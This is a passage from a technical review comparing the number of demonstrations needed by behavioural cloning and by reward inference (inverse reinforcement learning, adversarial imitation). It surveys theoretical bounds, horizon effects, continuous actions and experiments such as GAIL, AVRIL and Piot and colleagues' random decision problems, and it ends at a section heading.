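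Li and colleagues interpret this difference as a fundamental gap between cloning and adversarial imitation. It doesn't seem to be a gap between cloning and reward inference in general. If the dynamics are known, a learner can plan for each of the 100 goals and obtain a list of 100 policies. The elimination argument applies to that list like any other, and gives 4.6/ε:

| ε | Cloning over all 4¹⁰⁰ policies | Adversarial imitation, 100 rewards | Likelihood over 100 planned policies |
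|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,390 | 460 | 46 |
| 0.033 | 4,200 | 4,200 | 140 |
| 0.01 | 13,900 | 46,000 | 460 |

The last column gives the bound for reward inference by likelihood, as in Bayesian IRL, which is 30 times smaller than the bound for cloning at every ε. However, it rests on a stronger assumption than adversarial imitation does, because the expert must follow one of the 100 planned policies exactly. Adversarial imitation needs the expert's true reward to be among the candidates, but the expert may pursue it clumsily or out of habit, since the learner only has to match the expert on average. Its extra factor of 1/ε can therefore be seen as the additional data needed when the learner doesn't rely on a model of the expert.

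If the dynamics are deterministic too, Li and colleagues' bound improves to log |𝓡| / ε. But they also assume a fixed starting state, so every demonstration is then identical and one contains all the available information. The 1/ε factor in this case comes from looseness in the analysis.

All of these savings come from having only 100 goals. If each of the 100 states could have any of four reward levels, there would be 4¹⁰⁰ rewards, and the logarithm would be 139 again. A prior can reduce the dependence on this count. If the learner chooses the policy with the highest prior probability among those that fit the data, the elimination argument still works, with log |Π| replaced by log(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the expert's policy. When the induced policy prior gives p = 1/100, log(1/p) is 4.6, however many other policies have some probability. When p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it is 230, which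 is worse than the 139 from treating all 4¹⁰⁰ policies as equally likely.

### Experts who randomise

Cloning loses its 1/ε rate if the expert's choices are random. Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall whose main term is σ√(log |Π| / n), where σ² now measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its return. Reaching a shortfall of ε then takes about σ² log |Π| / ε² demonstrations. A lower bound that matches except for the logarithm shows that no imitation learner can avoid this slower rate in general. For example, copying a driver who turns right 80% of the time requires estimating that frequency, and the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√n.

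With a random expert, both bounds that Li and colleagues compare scale as 1/ε², so the ranking no longer changes with ε, and the smaller class always has the better guarantee. This case matters because reward inference usually models the expert as a soft-optimal policy, which is random.

The earlier *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict this. It showed that in tabular problems cloning achieves a rate of 1/n, up to a logarithm, even for random experts. But that rate is for the shortfall averaged over possible data sets, and any particular clone is still off by about 1/√n. For example, a clone trained on ten turns may estimate the frequency of right turns as 0.7 or 0.9 when the truth is 0.8. If turning right is the better choice, the first clone does worse than the expert and the second does better, so the errors cancel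 on average. Foster and colleagues suspect that the faster average rate is an artefact of small tables, where the estimated frequencies are unbiased.

### Rewards with adjustable weights

Most applied work gives the reward a set of adjustable weights instead of a list of goals. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, fitted 22 weights to taxi routes. For linear rewards like these, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the error of min-max IRL, the method described earlier as equivalent to likelihood fitting, falls as 1/n. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to a whole trip. The squared error in the weights, suitably scaled, also falls as 1/n. Earlier analyses of inverse reinforcement learning had only reached 1/√n.

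In the simplest case, where the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward in the class, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of trips. With 22 weights and 1,000 trips, this is 0.011. A policy table that lists the probability of each action in each state has 300 free probabilities for 100 states and 4 actions. The same classical formula then gives 0.15, provided the expert visits every state. The linear reward would therefore need about a fourteenth of the data to reach the same divergence.

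The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. The features must be bounded, and the learner must be able to compute soft-optimal policies, which requires knowing the dynamics. Changing the weights in any direction must change behaviour. Two features that always rise and fall together would violate this condition, though Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say the analysis extends to such cases if one ignores the directions that don't affect behaviour. The number of demonstrations must exceed a threshold, though a version of the theorem without the threshold holds with larger constants. The expert need not visit every state or be soft-optimal for any reward in the class. If no reward in the class fits the expert exactly, the learner's divergence is at most a constant multiple of the smallest achievable divergence, plus the 1/n term.

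For a random expert, Foster and colleagues' conversion makes the shortfall in return proportional to the square root of the divergence, so a divergence that falls as 1/n again requires about σ²d/ε² demonstrations, rather than a number proportional to 1/ε. The result improves on older theory for inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give reward inference a faster rate than cloning. Cloning achieves the same d/n when the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term, so reward inference can again save demonstrations only if the reward has fewer weights than the policy.

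Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound on the error in estimating the expert's weights. Even if the learner knew in advance that the weights lay in some tiny region, any estimate would have a squared error of at least a constant times βd/n half the time, where β is the temperature. This matches their upper bound, up to logarithmic factors, if the dynamics are deterministic and the expert fits the class. The lower bound doesn't limit how well a cloner can imitate the expert.

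Random dynamics add noise to the min-max estimate, so its error can behave as if there were more than d weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect likelihood fitting to avoid this extra error when the expert belongs to the assumed class. But the likelihood loss can be non-convex, so they leave open whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and practical to compute, even in simple tabular problems.

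Min-max IRL may have another advantage if only return matters. When the reward class contains the reward used for scoring, the method directly controls how far its return falls short of the expert's, without having to reproduce the expert's whole distribution over trips. Adversarial imitation can tolerate a clumsy expert for the same reason.

### Doing without a policy class

The cloning bounds assume that the expert's policy is in Π. Foster and colleagues also give bounds for experts outside Π, but these include an error term that more data cannot remove. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, consider the assumption implausible for human data, because people's behaviour shifts over time and depends on things that the recorded state leaves out. They drop it and instead assume an environment in which, for every policy, an action's long-run value is a linear function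 of d known features.

The SPOIL algorithm works offline and needs neither trial runs nor a model of the dynamics. It relies on the fact that the learner's shortfall in return exactly equals the average difference in long-run value between the expert's actions and the learner's, measured at the states the expert visited. Both values assume that the learner takes over afterwards. The right value function is unknown, so SPOIL optimises against the worst case. In each round, a critic picks the value function under which the expert's actions most outscore the learner's, and the learner then raises the probability of actions that score well under it. The algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

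The resulting bound is d / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where γ is the discount factor. Older methods that also make no assumption about the expert's policy, such as Abbeel and Ng's, achieve d / ((1 − γ)²ε²), but they require a linear reward and known dynamics. With γ = 0.9, their bound is 100 times smaller. Part of this gap may come from the proofs, but it gives an idea of how much data known dynamics could save.

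For value functions that aren't linear, the bound rises to log N / ((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴), where N is the effective number of value functions. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is a trillion times log N. But Moulin and colleagues report that a neural-network version of SPOIL did better than cloning on standard benchmarks, so the worst-case figure is a poor guide to practice. Li and colleagues add that a class of value functions is generally larger than the corresponding reward class, because one reward leads to different values under different policies. SPOIL therefore avoids depending on the size of the policy class, but doesn't get the full benefit of a small reward class.

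### How much long tasks hurt cloning

The second possible saving comes from the dynamics, and the traditional argument for it is compounding error. For years, the standard analysis was that cloning's shortfall grows with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in a demonstration. With n demonstrations, the clone's error rate per step falls to about log |Π| / n. A clone with error rate e per step may lose up to a fraction H × e of the total reward, because one early mistake can ruin every later step. If each step can earn a reward of 1, the total reward is up to H, so the shortfall can reach about H² log |Π| / n.

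Foster and colleagues point out that each part is tight on its own, but the combination can be too pessimistic. Suppose H = 100 and the clone goes wrong on one trip in a hundred. If it disagrees with the expert at every step of that trip, its error rate per step is 1%. By the second part of the argument, it could then lose all the reward, but it actually loses at most 1%. If it instead makes one fatal mistake at the start of the trip, the factor of H is justified, but the error rate per step is only 0.01%. The old bound is too pessimistic here because it combines the first case's error rate with the second case's loss per mistake.

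As in the elimination argument, Foster and colleagues count wrong trips rather than wrong steps. This is natural for cloning with the log loss, because minimising that loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trips. For a deterministic expert, their bound on the shortfall is 8 log(2|Π|/δ) / n when the total reward is at most 1, and H does not appear in it. With a reward of up to 1 per step, the bound grows linearly with H rather than quadratically.

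The earlier clone takes a wrong turn at one intersection in a hundred, so it goes wrong on 63% of hundred-intersection trips. The chance that it matches ten recorded trips of that length at every intersection is about 0.00004. A long demonstration tests the policy many times, so the data usually rule out a policy this bad before anyone deploys it.

log |Π| can itself depend on the horizon. With 100 states, 4 actions and one rule for all steps, it is 139. With a separate rule for each of 50 steps, it is about 6,930. Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in tabular problems, which is compatible with the more favourable result because the policies in their proof have a separate rule for each step. Neural-network policies nearly always share parameters across steps, so the more favourable result probably applies to them, as long as the network can represent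 the expert.

Foster and colleagues trained clones to control a simulated walking robot and to play the Atari game Beamrider. With total reward held to a fixed scale, the shortfall on these tasks did not grow with the horizon. It did grow when the task was to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex policy.

They also give a lower bound that limits how much reward inference could help here. Their example has two states, two actions, two candidate policies and two candidate rewards. Even if the learner knows the dynamics and can query the expert, it cannot guarantee a shortfall below a constant times H/n, the rate that cloning already achieves. When the policy class is as small as the reward class, planning cannot improve the worst-case rate.

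### What known dynamics add

Known dynamics do help when each step has its own rule. For tabular problems with a reward of up to 1 per step, Rajaraman and colleagues proved these rates for a deterministic expert, where S is the number of states:

- without the dynamics, the shortfall is SH²/n, and no learner can do better in the worst case, even one that can ask the expert for the right action as it goes;
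- with known dynamics, an algorithm called Mimic-MD achieves SH^(3/2)/n.

The improvement is a factor of √H, so a task with 100 steps would need a tenth of the demonstrations. Mimic-MD splits the data in half and copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the second half to estimate how often the expert reaches each state and takes each action there after leaving the states covered by the first half. It then chooses a policy that reproduces those frequencies under the known dynamics. Few of the expert's trajectories leave the covered states, so errors in matching them have little effect on the policy's performance.

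*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) attributes the gain to recovery from mistakes. To beat the quadratic rate, the learner must plan far ahead, so that a mistake at one step makes further mistakes less likely instead of more. The best lower bound from the 2020 work was SH/n, which left room for a saving of up to a factor of H. Rajaraman and colleagues did not prove that knowing the dynamics helps when the expert is random.

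Mimic-MD has no reward model, so its saving in demonstrations comes from the dynamics alone. Likelihood fitting over all deterministic policies would not achieve this saving, because every policy that copies the recorded actions maximises the likelihood equally, and the worst of these policies is no better than plain cloning. Bayesian reward inference uses its prior to choose among them, while Mimic-MD uses the expert's state frequencies, which are not part of the action likelihood.

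### Continuous actions

The favourable horizon results depend on the clone being able to match the expert's actions exactly. It can do this when the actions are turns at intersections, but when they are steering angles it is always slightly off, so it would never agree with the expert for a whole trip.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance dies away exponentially fast. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

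The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but destabilises the other, and there are too few demonstrations to tell which system the learner is in. Applying no control would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two systems unstable. In a simulation of such a problem, applying no control ended with smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

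The result does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it also applies to inverse reinforcement learning that has no further contact with the environment. Inferring a reward does not avoid the problem if the learner doesn't know what its actions will do. Simchowitz and colleagues note that some procedures do avoid it when the dynamics are known, though these procedures may take too much computation to be practical.

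Plain cloning also avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. The lower bound for stable systems doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at a time, or diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Both did better than plain cloning in the simulation. If the system can be unstable, however, no method that relies on the demonstrations alone avoids the exponential growth.

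Simchowitz and colleagues constructed these examples to be worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. But the examples do show that knowing the dynamics can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by far more than the factor of √H in the tabular results.

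## When does reward inference win in small, controlled experiments?

Small experiments can show which method needs fewer demonstrations on an ordinary problem, which worst-case bounds can't, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can record as many demonstrations as the test requires. In the most systematic of these experiments, from 2013, reward inference did best against cloning when the reward depended only on the state, and lost to cloning when every action in every state had its own random reward. Adversarial imitation later beat cloning by wide margins on simulated robots. Those margins are harder to interpret, because the experimenters discarded about 95% of each demonstration before training and let the adversarial learners practise for millions of steps in a simulator.

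### Bounds that favour cloning

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, asked whether it is worth estimating a reward at all, and began with theory. Let ε be the clone's error rate, meaning how often it picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert visits. They proved that the clone's long-run value falls short of the expert's by at most

2 R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

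where R_max is the largest absolute reward. This is the discounted version of the old quadratic bound on cloning, with 1/(1 − γ) in the role of the horizon H. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 20,000ε. Long-run values then lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can fall short by more than 200, and the bound is informative only if the clone errs less than 1% of the time.

Piot and colleagues compared cloning with SCIRL, an algorithm by Klein and colleagues that was the one reward-inference method with a similar guarantee. SCIRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For each state and action, it estimates how much of each feature the expert will go on to accumulate, such as the minutes of motorway driving left in the trip. It then trains a classifier to pick out the expert's actions from these totals, and uses the classifier's weights as the reward weights.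 SCIRL's bound contains the same error term as cloning's, plus a term for mistakes in the estimated totals. The bound also has a multiplier that can be large if the best policy for the inferred reward visits states that the expert rarely visits. Piot and colleagues concluded from this that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because cloning's bound holds for any reward, including the true one, while SCIRL's bound limits how far the *expert* falls short of the best policy under the *inferred* reward. A reward of zero everywhere would make that shortfall zero. Both bounds also take the error rate ε as given. If reward inference saves data, it presumably does so by reaching a lower error rate from the same demonstrations, which neither bound can show.

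### One hundred random decision problems

Piot and colleagues then tested the conclusion on 100 randomly generated decision problems. Each had 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and each action led to one of 2 to 5 next states with random probabilities. The expert followed the best policy for discount factor γ = 0.99. Each learner saw one trajectory of 50 to 500 steps, starting from a random state. They recorded 100 trajectories of each length per problem, for 10,000 runs per average. They scored each learner by the fraction of the expert's value it lost, averaged equally over all starting states, including those missing from the trajectory.

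The cloner was a classifier with a separate score for every action in every state. The experiments compared it with SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, a method by Boularias and colleagues that looks for behaviour matching the expert's feature totals while staying as close as possible to random behaviour. Relative entropy IRL also received 50 random trajectories of ten steps each. An exact planner with the true dynamics then turned each inferred reward into a policy. The cloner did not use the dynamics, so these experiments measure the combined benefit of a reward model and exact knowledge of the dynamics.

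The experimenters varied how they drew the expert's true reward, and later changed the dynamics as well:

| True reward | Same dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for every action in every state | Cloning pulls ahead as data grow | Cloning copes best |
| Zero for at least 98% of state-action pairs | Reward inference improves and cloning slips, mostly with little data | Reward inference beats a perfect copy of the expert, given enough data |
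| One random value per state, whatever the action | Reward inference ahead, cloning weaker still | Reward inference beats a perfect copy with less data |

### Why the planning horizon matters

Piot and colleagues explain this pattern by how far ahead the expert has to look. Suppose a problem has 75 states and seven actions, and each action in each state has its own reward, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best immediate reward in a state averages about 1.35, and the same is true of whichever state comes next, so a wrong choice loses little more than one step's reward. The expert's choices therefore depend mostly on immediate rewards, and cloning can learn them one state at a time, while a reward learner has to estimate 525 unrelated numbers from the same recording.

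With a state-only reward, all seven actions in a state give the same immediate reward. The expert prefers one of them only because of where it leads, perhaps many steps later, so a single wrong choice can keep the learner away from good states for a long time. Cloning's mistakes therefore do more harm, but the demonstrations are also more informative to a planner. Once a reward learner infers that a state is valuable, the planner can find the way there from every other state, including states the expert never visited.

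Sparse rewards have a similar effect. At most 10 of the 525 state-action pairs give any reward, and a clone that misses the rewarded action in one of those states may lose much of its total reward.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't rule out another one. A state-only reward requires more foresight, but it is also simpler, with 75 numbers instead of 525, and Piot and colleagues suggest that the simpler structure may be easier to learn. One could separate the two effects by keeping the reward fixed and varying γ, which they held at 0.99 throughout. They also say they have no proof of why the shape of the reward matters.

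### Changed dynamics

For the second set of experiments, Piot and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each problem. Every action could still lead to the same next states, but with new probabilities. In the city example, the roads would stay the same while the traffic lights and congestion changed. The experimenters trained the learners on demonstrations from the original problem and compared them with the best policy for the altered one.

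They also scored the original expert's policy in the altered problems. This is the best result to expect from behavioural cloning, since it amounts to copying the expert without error. When every action had its own reward, the expert's policy lost very little, because actions with high rewards before the change still had high rewards afterwards. With sparse and state-only rewards it lost much more, and both reward learners overtook it as the trajectories got longer.

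No amount of extra data would let a pure cloner close that gap, whereas in the unaltered problems cloning would eventually catch up. But the advantage depends on someone giving the planner the new transition probabilities, and the alterations were mild, since none of them closed a road or opened a new one.

### Bayesian methods with one to fifteen demonstrations

Another experiment compared cloning with Bayesian reward inference on standard control tasks, without giving the learners the dynamics. Chan and van der Schaar tested an algorithm called AVRIL on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft). They gave the learners 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 demonstrations, keeping only every twentieth step, or every fifth for LunarLander. No learner could interact with the environment during training. They then ran each trained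 policy for 300 episodes, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One outputs the long-run value of each action, and the other outputs a probability distribution over the reward. Training maximises the cloning log-likelihood minus two penalties. The first keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and the second applies when the reward implied by two consecutive action values is improbable under that distribution. Without these penalties, AVRIL is ordinary behavioural cloning.

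AVRIL reached the demonstrators' level on all three tasks, but it sometimes needed more demonstrations than the best methods designed for offline imitation. Chan and van der Schaar describe its performance as competitive and say their main aim was to learn about the demonstrator's preferences rather than to perform well on the tasks. These results are at most weak evidence that a reward model reduces the number of demonstrations needed when the learner has no model of the environment's dynamics to plan with.

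*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) got better results on the same tasks with the same numbers of demonstrations. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, samples from the posterior by a random walk, as Ramachandran and Amir's method does, but the walk moves through action values instead of rewards. Each move takes little computation because running the planner's equation backwards gives the reward without any planning. On a grid of 144 cells, ValueWalk needed 0.8 seconds per effective sample, compared with 246 seconds for the older method.

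ValueWalk reached expert level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to ValueWalk keeping many candidate value functions, while AVRIL keeps only one. Predictions on held-out data support this explanation. With few demonstrations, AVRIL's average log-probability for the expert's actions in LunarLander was about −10, a sign of severe overfitting, since it corresponds to a probability of 0.00005 for an action chosen from only four. ValueWalk's predictions improved steadily as demonstrations were added, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

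This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. Bajgar and colleagues took the cloning results from the AVRIL paper, where the clone was a single network with two layers of 64 units. ValueWalk used smaller networks, with as few as 8 units for CartPole, and averaged over thousands of samples. The researchers found that shrinking AVRIL's network didn't improve its performance. But neither paper includes a Bayesian cloner that averages over many policies without a reward model, which might also avoid overfitting.

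A smaller test in the same paper shows how knowing the dynamics helps. On a grid of nine cells, the expert walked around an obstacle with a reward of −30. AVRIL, which did not use the dynamics, rated the obstacle no worse than most other cells, because no demonstration had entered it. A version with known dynamics corrected this because it accounted for the expert's choice not to go through the obstacle.

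### Adversarial imitation on simulated robots

The best-known evidence against cloning comes from adversarial imitation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the method usually known as GAIL, which gets its reward from a learned classifier that scores one state-action pair at a time. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. The table shows average returns over 50 episodes, and the GAIL figure for Reacher is the best of several settings.

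| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Humanoid (walking) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (moving an arm to a target) | 4 | −11.0 | −32.4 | −4.1 |
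| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −5.0 | −4.1 |

GAIL matched the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper with four demonstrations, while cloning fell slightly short with 25. But GAIL also had to interact with the environment, for 25 million steps on each of these tasks (500 rounds of 50,000) and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to the experience needed to train the experts from the true reward.

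Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, investigated two possible causes of the gap between adversarial methods and cloning. The first is that adversarial methods match the states the expert visits as well as the expert's actions in them. The second is that the methods differ when there are several good options. Suppose an expert steers left around a lake half the time and right the other half. Cloning trains a policy to cover everything the expert did, and a policy too simple to represent both options may average them and drive into the water. Some adversarial methods tend to settle on one side.

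Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL to separate these explanations. This adversarial method matches the expert's states but, like cloning, tries to cover everything the expert did. They compared it with cloning and AIRL, Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning method, on four simulated robots with 4, 16 and 32 demonstrations. FAIRL and AIRL beat cloning in every comparison. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924. Because FAIRL also tries to cover everything the expert did, they concluded that most of the gain comes from matching states. They left the other explanation open because their experts didn't have several distinct ways of doing the task.

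The experiment doesn't separate the effect of matching the expert's states from the effect of having trial runs, because AIRL and FAIRL had both and cloning had neither. DAgger, which uses no reward model, scored about as well as AIRL and FAIRL did with 32 demonstrations, but it also had the expert label the states it reached, 8,000 in each of 200 rounds, or about 1.6 million in total. So a reward model isn't necessary for good performance on these tasks, though it may greatly reduce the labelling an expert has to do.

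### Thinned demonstrations and weak baselines

Each demonstration in these experiments is a small sample of a full trajectory. In the GAIL experiments, Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 state-action pairs per trajectory, so four demonstrations gave the learner about 200 pairs. They held out 30% of the behavioural cloning data for validation, which left about 140 pairs for training. Even with 25 demonstrations, cloning trained on about 875 pairs, fewer than the 1,000 in one full HalfCheetah episode. Ghasemipour and colleagues kept one step in twenty, starting from a random offset, and describe this as the standard protocol for adversarial methods.

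Thinning hurts cloning much more than it hurts adversarial imitation, because cloning has no other source of information about the missing steps, whereas an adversarial learner can fill them in with its own trial runs. Thinning also makes the task artificially hard, since the main burden of collecting a demonstration is usually the expert's time, and recording every step adds almost nothing to it. The Reacher results fit this account. Episodes last only 50 steps, so keeping 50 pairs removes almost nothing, and cloning was well ahead with 4 demonstrations and roughly level with 11 and 18.

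The cloning baselines also show signs of poor training. On Walker, a two-legged simulated robot, the clone's score in Ho and Ermon's GAIL experiments fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18. The score of Ghasemipour and colleagues' clone fell from 1,804 with 4 to 726 with 32. More data should not make a well-trained clone so much worse. Chance may explain part of these drops, because Ho and Ermon averaged over several training runs only on Reacher and the classic control tasks, and Ghasemipour and colleagues used three runs per setting.

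Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, tested a stronger clone on complete trajectories. ValueDice is an adversarial method that had beaten cloning even without interacting with the environment. They showed that ValueDice can reduce to cloning in this offline setting, and that cloning with weight decay, a routine penalty on large network weights, also comes close to the expert. ValueDice did not work on thinned trajectories. Its apparent advantage over cloning had come from a better-regularised fit to complete trajectories, and weight decay had nearly the same effect without involving rewards.

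Their result doesn't overturn the GAIL comparison, because ValueDice had no trial runs in the offline setting. With thinned data and a good simulator, the advantage of adversarial imitation is probably real, because it is large and Ghasemipour and colleagues found it again with different algorithms. But this doesn't show that an engineer with four complete recordings needs GAIL. A fairer test would give every method complete recordings. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) did this only for cloning, which received all 16 expert trajectories in full, while the adversarial methods were at a disadvantage with only 50 samples from each.

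### Conditions for a saving

Reward inference seems to need fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning under three conditions. For each condition, the advantage shrank or vanished in an experiment when that condition was absent.

- **The reward depends mainly on which states the learner reaches.** When Piot and colleagues gave every action its own random reward, cloning won.
- **The learner has accurate dynamics or plenty of trial runs.** AVRIL had neither, and was merely competitive with other offline methods.
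- **The learner will face states that the demonstrations cover badly.** With complete trajectories and weight decay, Li, Xu and colleagues' clone was already close to the expert, which left little for a reward model to improve.

These experiments used different tasks and algorithms, so they don't show how the conditions interact. Simulated walking and running tasks plausibly meet all three conditions when the demonstrations are subsampled. Their rewards depend largely on speed and posture, the learner can use the simulator freely, and a robot that stumbles soon reaches a state no expert visited.

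In a nearly opposite setting, Chan and van der Schaar also trained their methods on intensive-care records to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator. Nobody can experiment on the patients, and the test cases came from the same hospital records as the training data. Every method scored between 0.904 and 0.920 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AVRIL scored 0.917, and a policy retrained from its inferred reward alone scored 0.904.

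## Does the advantage survive a reward model flexible enough to explain any behaviour?

In the corridor and in the theoretical bounds, reward inference saved demonstrations because its reward class was small: nine goals, for example, or 22 weights. A large neural network that takes a state and an action as input can represent almost any reward. A sceptic could argue that this removes the saving:

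1. A large enough reward class contains a reward for every policy.
2. Requiring a policy to be soft-optimal for some reward in the class then excludes nothing.
3. Any saving must therefore come from a prior that favours some rewards, or from the way training searches the class.
4. Large networks supply no useful preference of either kind, so reward inference needs as many demonstrations as cloning.

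The first three steps hold if the reward can depend on the action. The family of equivalent rewards described earlier can then explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) also proves. In the corridor, such a reward has 18 numbers, one for each direction in each cell, while the policy has only nine.

Modelling the expert as soft-optimal rules out constant rewards, because an expert with a constant reward would act at random. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) makes this point for a wide family of policy regularisers, including the entropy bonus. The habit reward β log p isn't constant, so the soft-optimal model doesn't rule it out.

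If the reward depends only on the state, even the first step can fail. Consider a problem with 75 states and seven actions, about the size of those Piot and colleagues generated. A policy has 450 free probabilities and a state-only reward has 75 numbers, so with known dynamics most policies aren't soft-optimal for any such reward, however large the network. The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because a class can contain every reward without making them all equally likely.

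### The corridor with a flexible reward

The expert in the nine-cell corridor stepped right at cells 5 and 6, and a learner that assumed a single goal gave a 0.90 chance of "right" at cell 2. A more flexible learner could assume that the reward for each action is β log p, where p is the action's probability in that cell, and put a separate, uniform prior on the chance of stepping right in each cell. Planning for this reward returns p, so the steps at cells 5 and 6 are no longer evidence about cell 2. The prediction there falls back to 0.50, as in behavioural cloning, so reward inference loses its advantage under this prior.

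Suppose instead that the learner gives half its prior probability to these habit rewards and half to the nine goals. The class is as flexible as before, since the habit rewards alone cover every policy. The two observed steps have an average probability of 0.33 under the goals (2.97 divided by 9) and 0.25 under the habit rewards. The probability that the expert has a goal therefore rises from 50% to 57%, and the predicted probability of a step right at cell 2 is 0.73. It was 0.63 before the expert moved, because most goals lie to the right of cell 2.

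The table shows how the prediction at cell 2 depends on the prior probability of a goal. In the last column, the expert has stepped right once in each of cells 3 to 8.

| Prior probability of a single goal | After steps at cells 5 and 6 | After steps at cells 3 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A flexible learner has to use some of its demonstrations to determine whether the expert has a goal at all. If its prior gives this a low probability, six steps are far too few to overcome that prior, and most of the data saving disappears in practice even though the class of rewards contains the right one.

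The flexibility also helps when no single goal can explain the expert's behaviour, as with the expert who heads for the nearer end of the corridor. Six steps from this expert, one left in each of cells 2 to 4 and one right in each of cells 6 to 8, are together about 59 times as probable under the habit rewards as under the goals. The mixed learner soon puts little weight on goals and does about as well as a cloner, while a learner restricted to goals stays wrong.

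A prior can link the cells without specifying a goal. Suppose each cell has its own independent reward, which doesn't depend on the direction the expert steps, and the expert collects the reward at cell 7 once, on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the long-run values of "right" and "left" is 0.73 times as large at cell 2 as at cell 5, because cell 2 is three steps further away and 0.9³ is 0.73. A step right at cell 5 is therefore evidence about cell 2 as well, though weaker than under the single-goal prior, because a reward somewhere in cells 1 to 4 could outweigh the one at cell 7. A smooth prior, under which neighbouring cells tend to have similar rewards, would link the cells further.

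### Where a preference for simple rewards comes from

Belomestny and colleagues mention regularisers that encourage smooth or sparse rewards. In the corridor, the choice of regulariser matters a lot. The reward for heading to cell 7 is the same in every cell except that one. The habit reward for the same policy has 18 entries, and at least ten of them differ from the most common value. A penalty that counts the entries that differ from a baseline therefore favours the goal reward, while a penalty on squared size can favour the habit reward, as the least-squares convention did earlier. A preference for sparse rewards can thus supply the prior that reward inference needs, but a general preference for small rewards may not.

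Restricting the input is a cruder and probably more reliable method. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one example, Fu and colleagues' AIRL, which builds a potential function over states into its classifier. This function serves as the shaping term f, so the rest of the classifier can contain a reward that depends only on states. Engineers can then discard the shaping term when they move the reward to a new setting.

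GAIL's regulariser is much weaker. It averages a penalty for low rewards over the expert's own state-action pairs, so it hardly constrains the reward anywhere else. Once the learner matches the expert, the best possible classifier outputs one half for every pair, and the reward it implies is constant. This is fine for imitation, because the learner already has a policy by then, but it gives no reason to expect the reward to be useful elsewhere.

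Weight penalties and the training of neural networks also favour simple functions, but cloning benefits from them too. Weight decay brought Li, Xu and colleagues' clone close to the expert. The same penalty can still affect a reward and a policy differently. Distance from cell 7 is a smooth function, whereas the policy for reaching cell 7 changes abruptly there. A network biased towards smooth functions would learn the distance easily but blur the abrupt change in the policy. So network training can help reward inference more than it helps cloning, but only on tasks where the reward is simpler than the policy.

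### Learned rewards on new starts and goals

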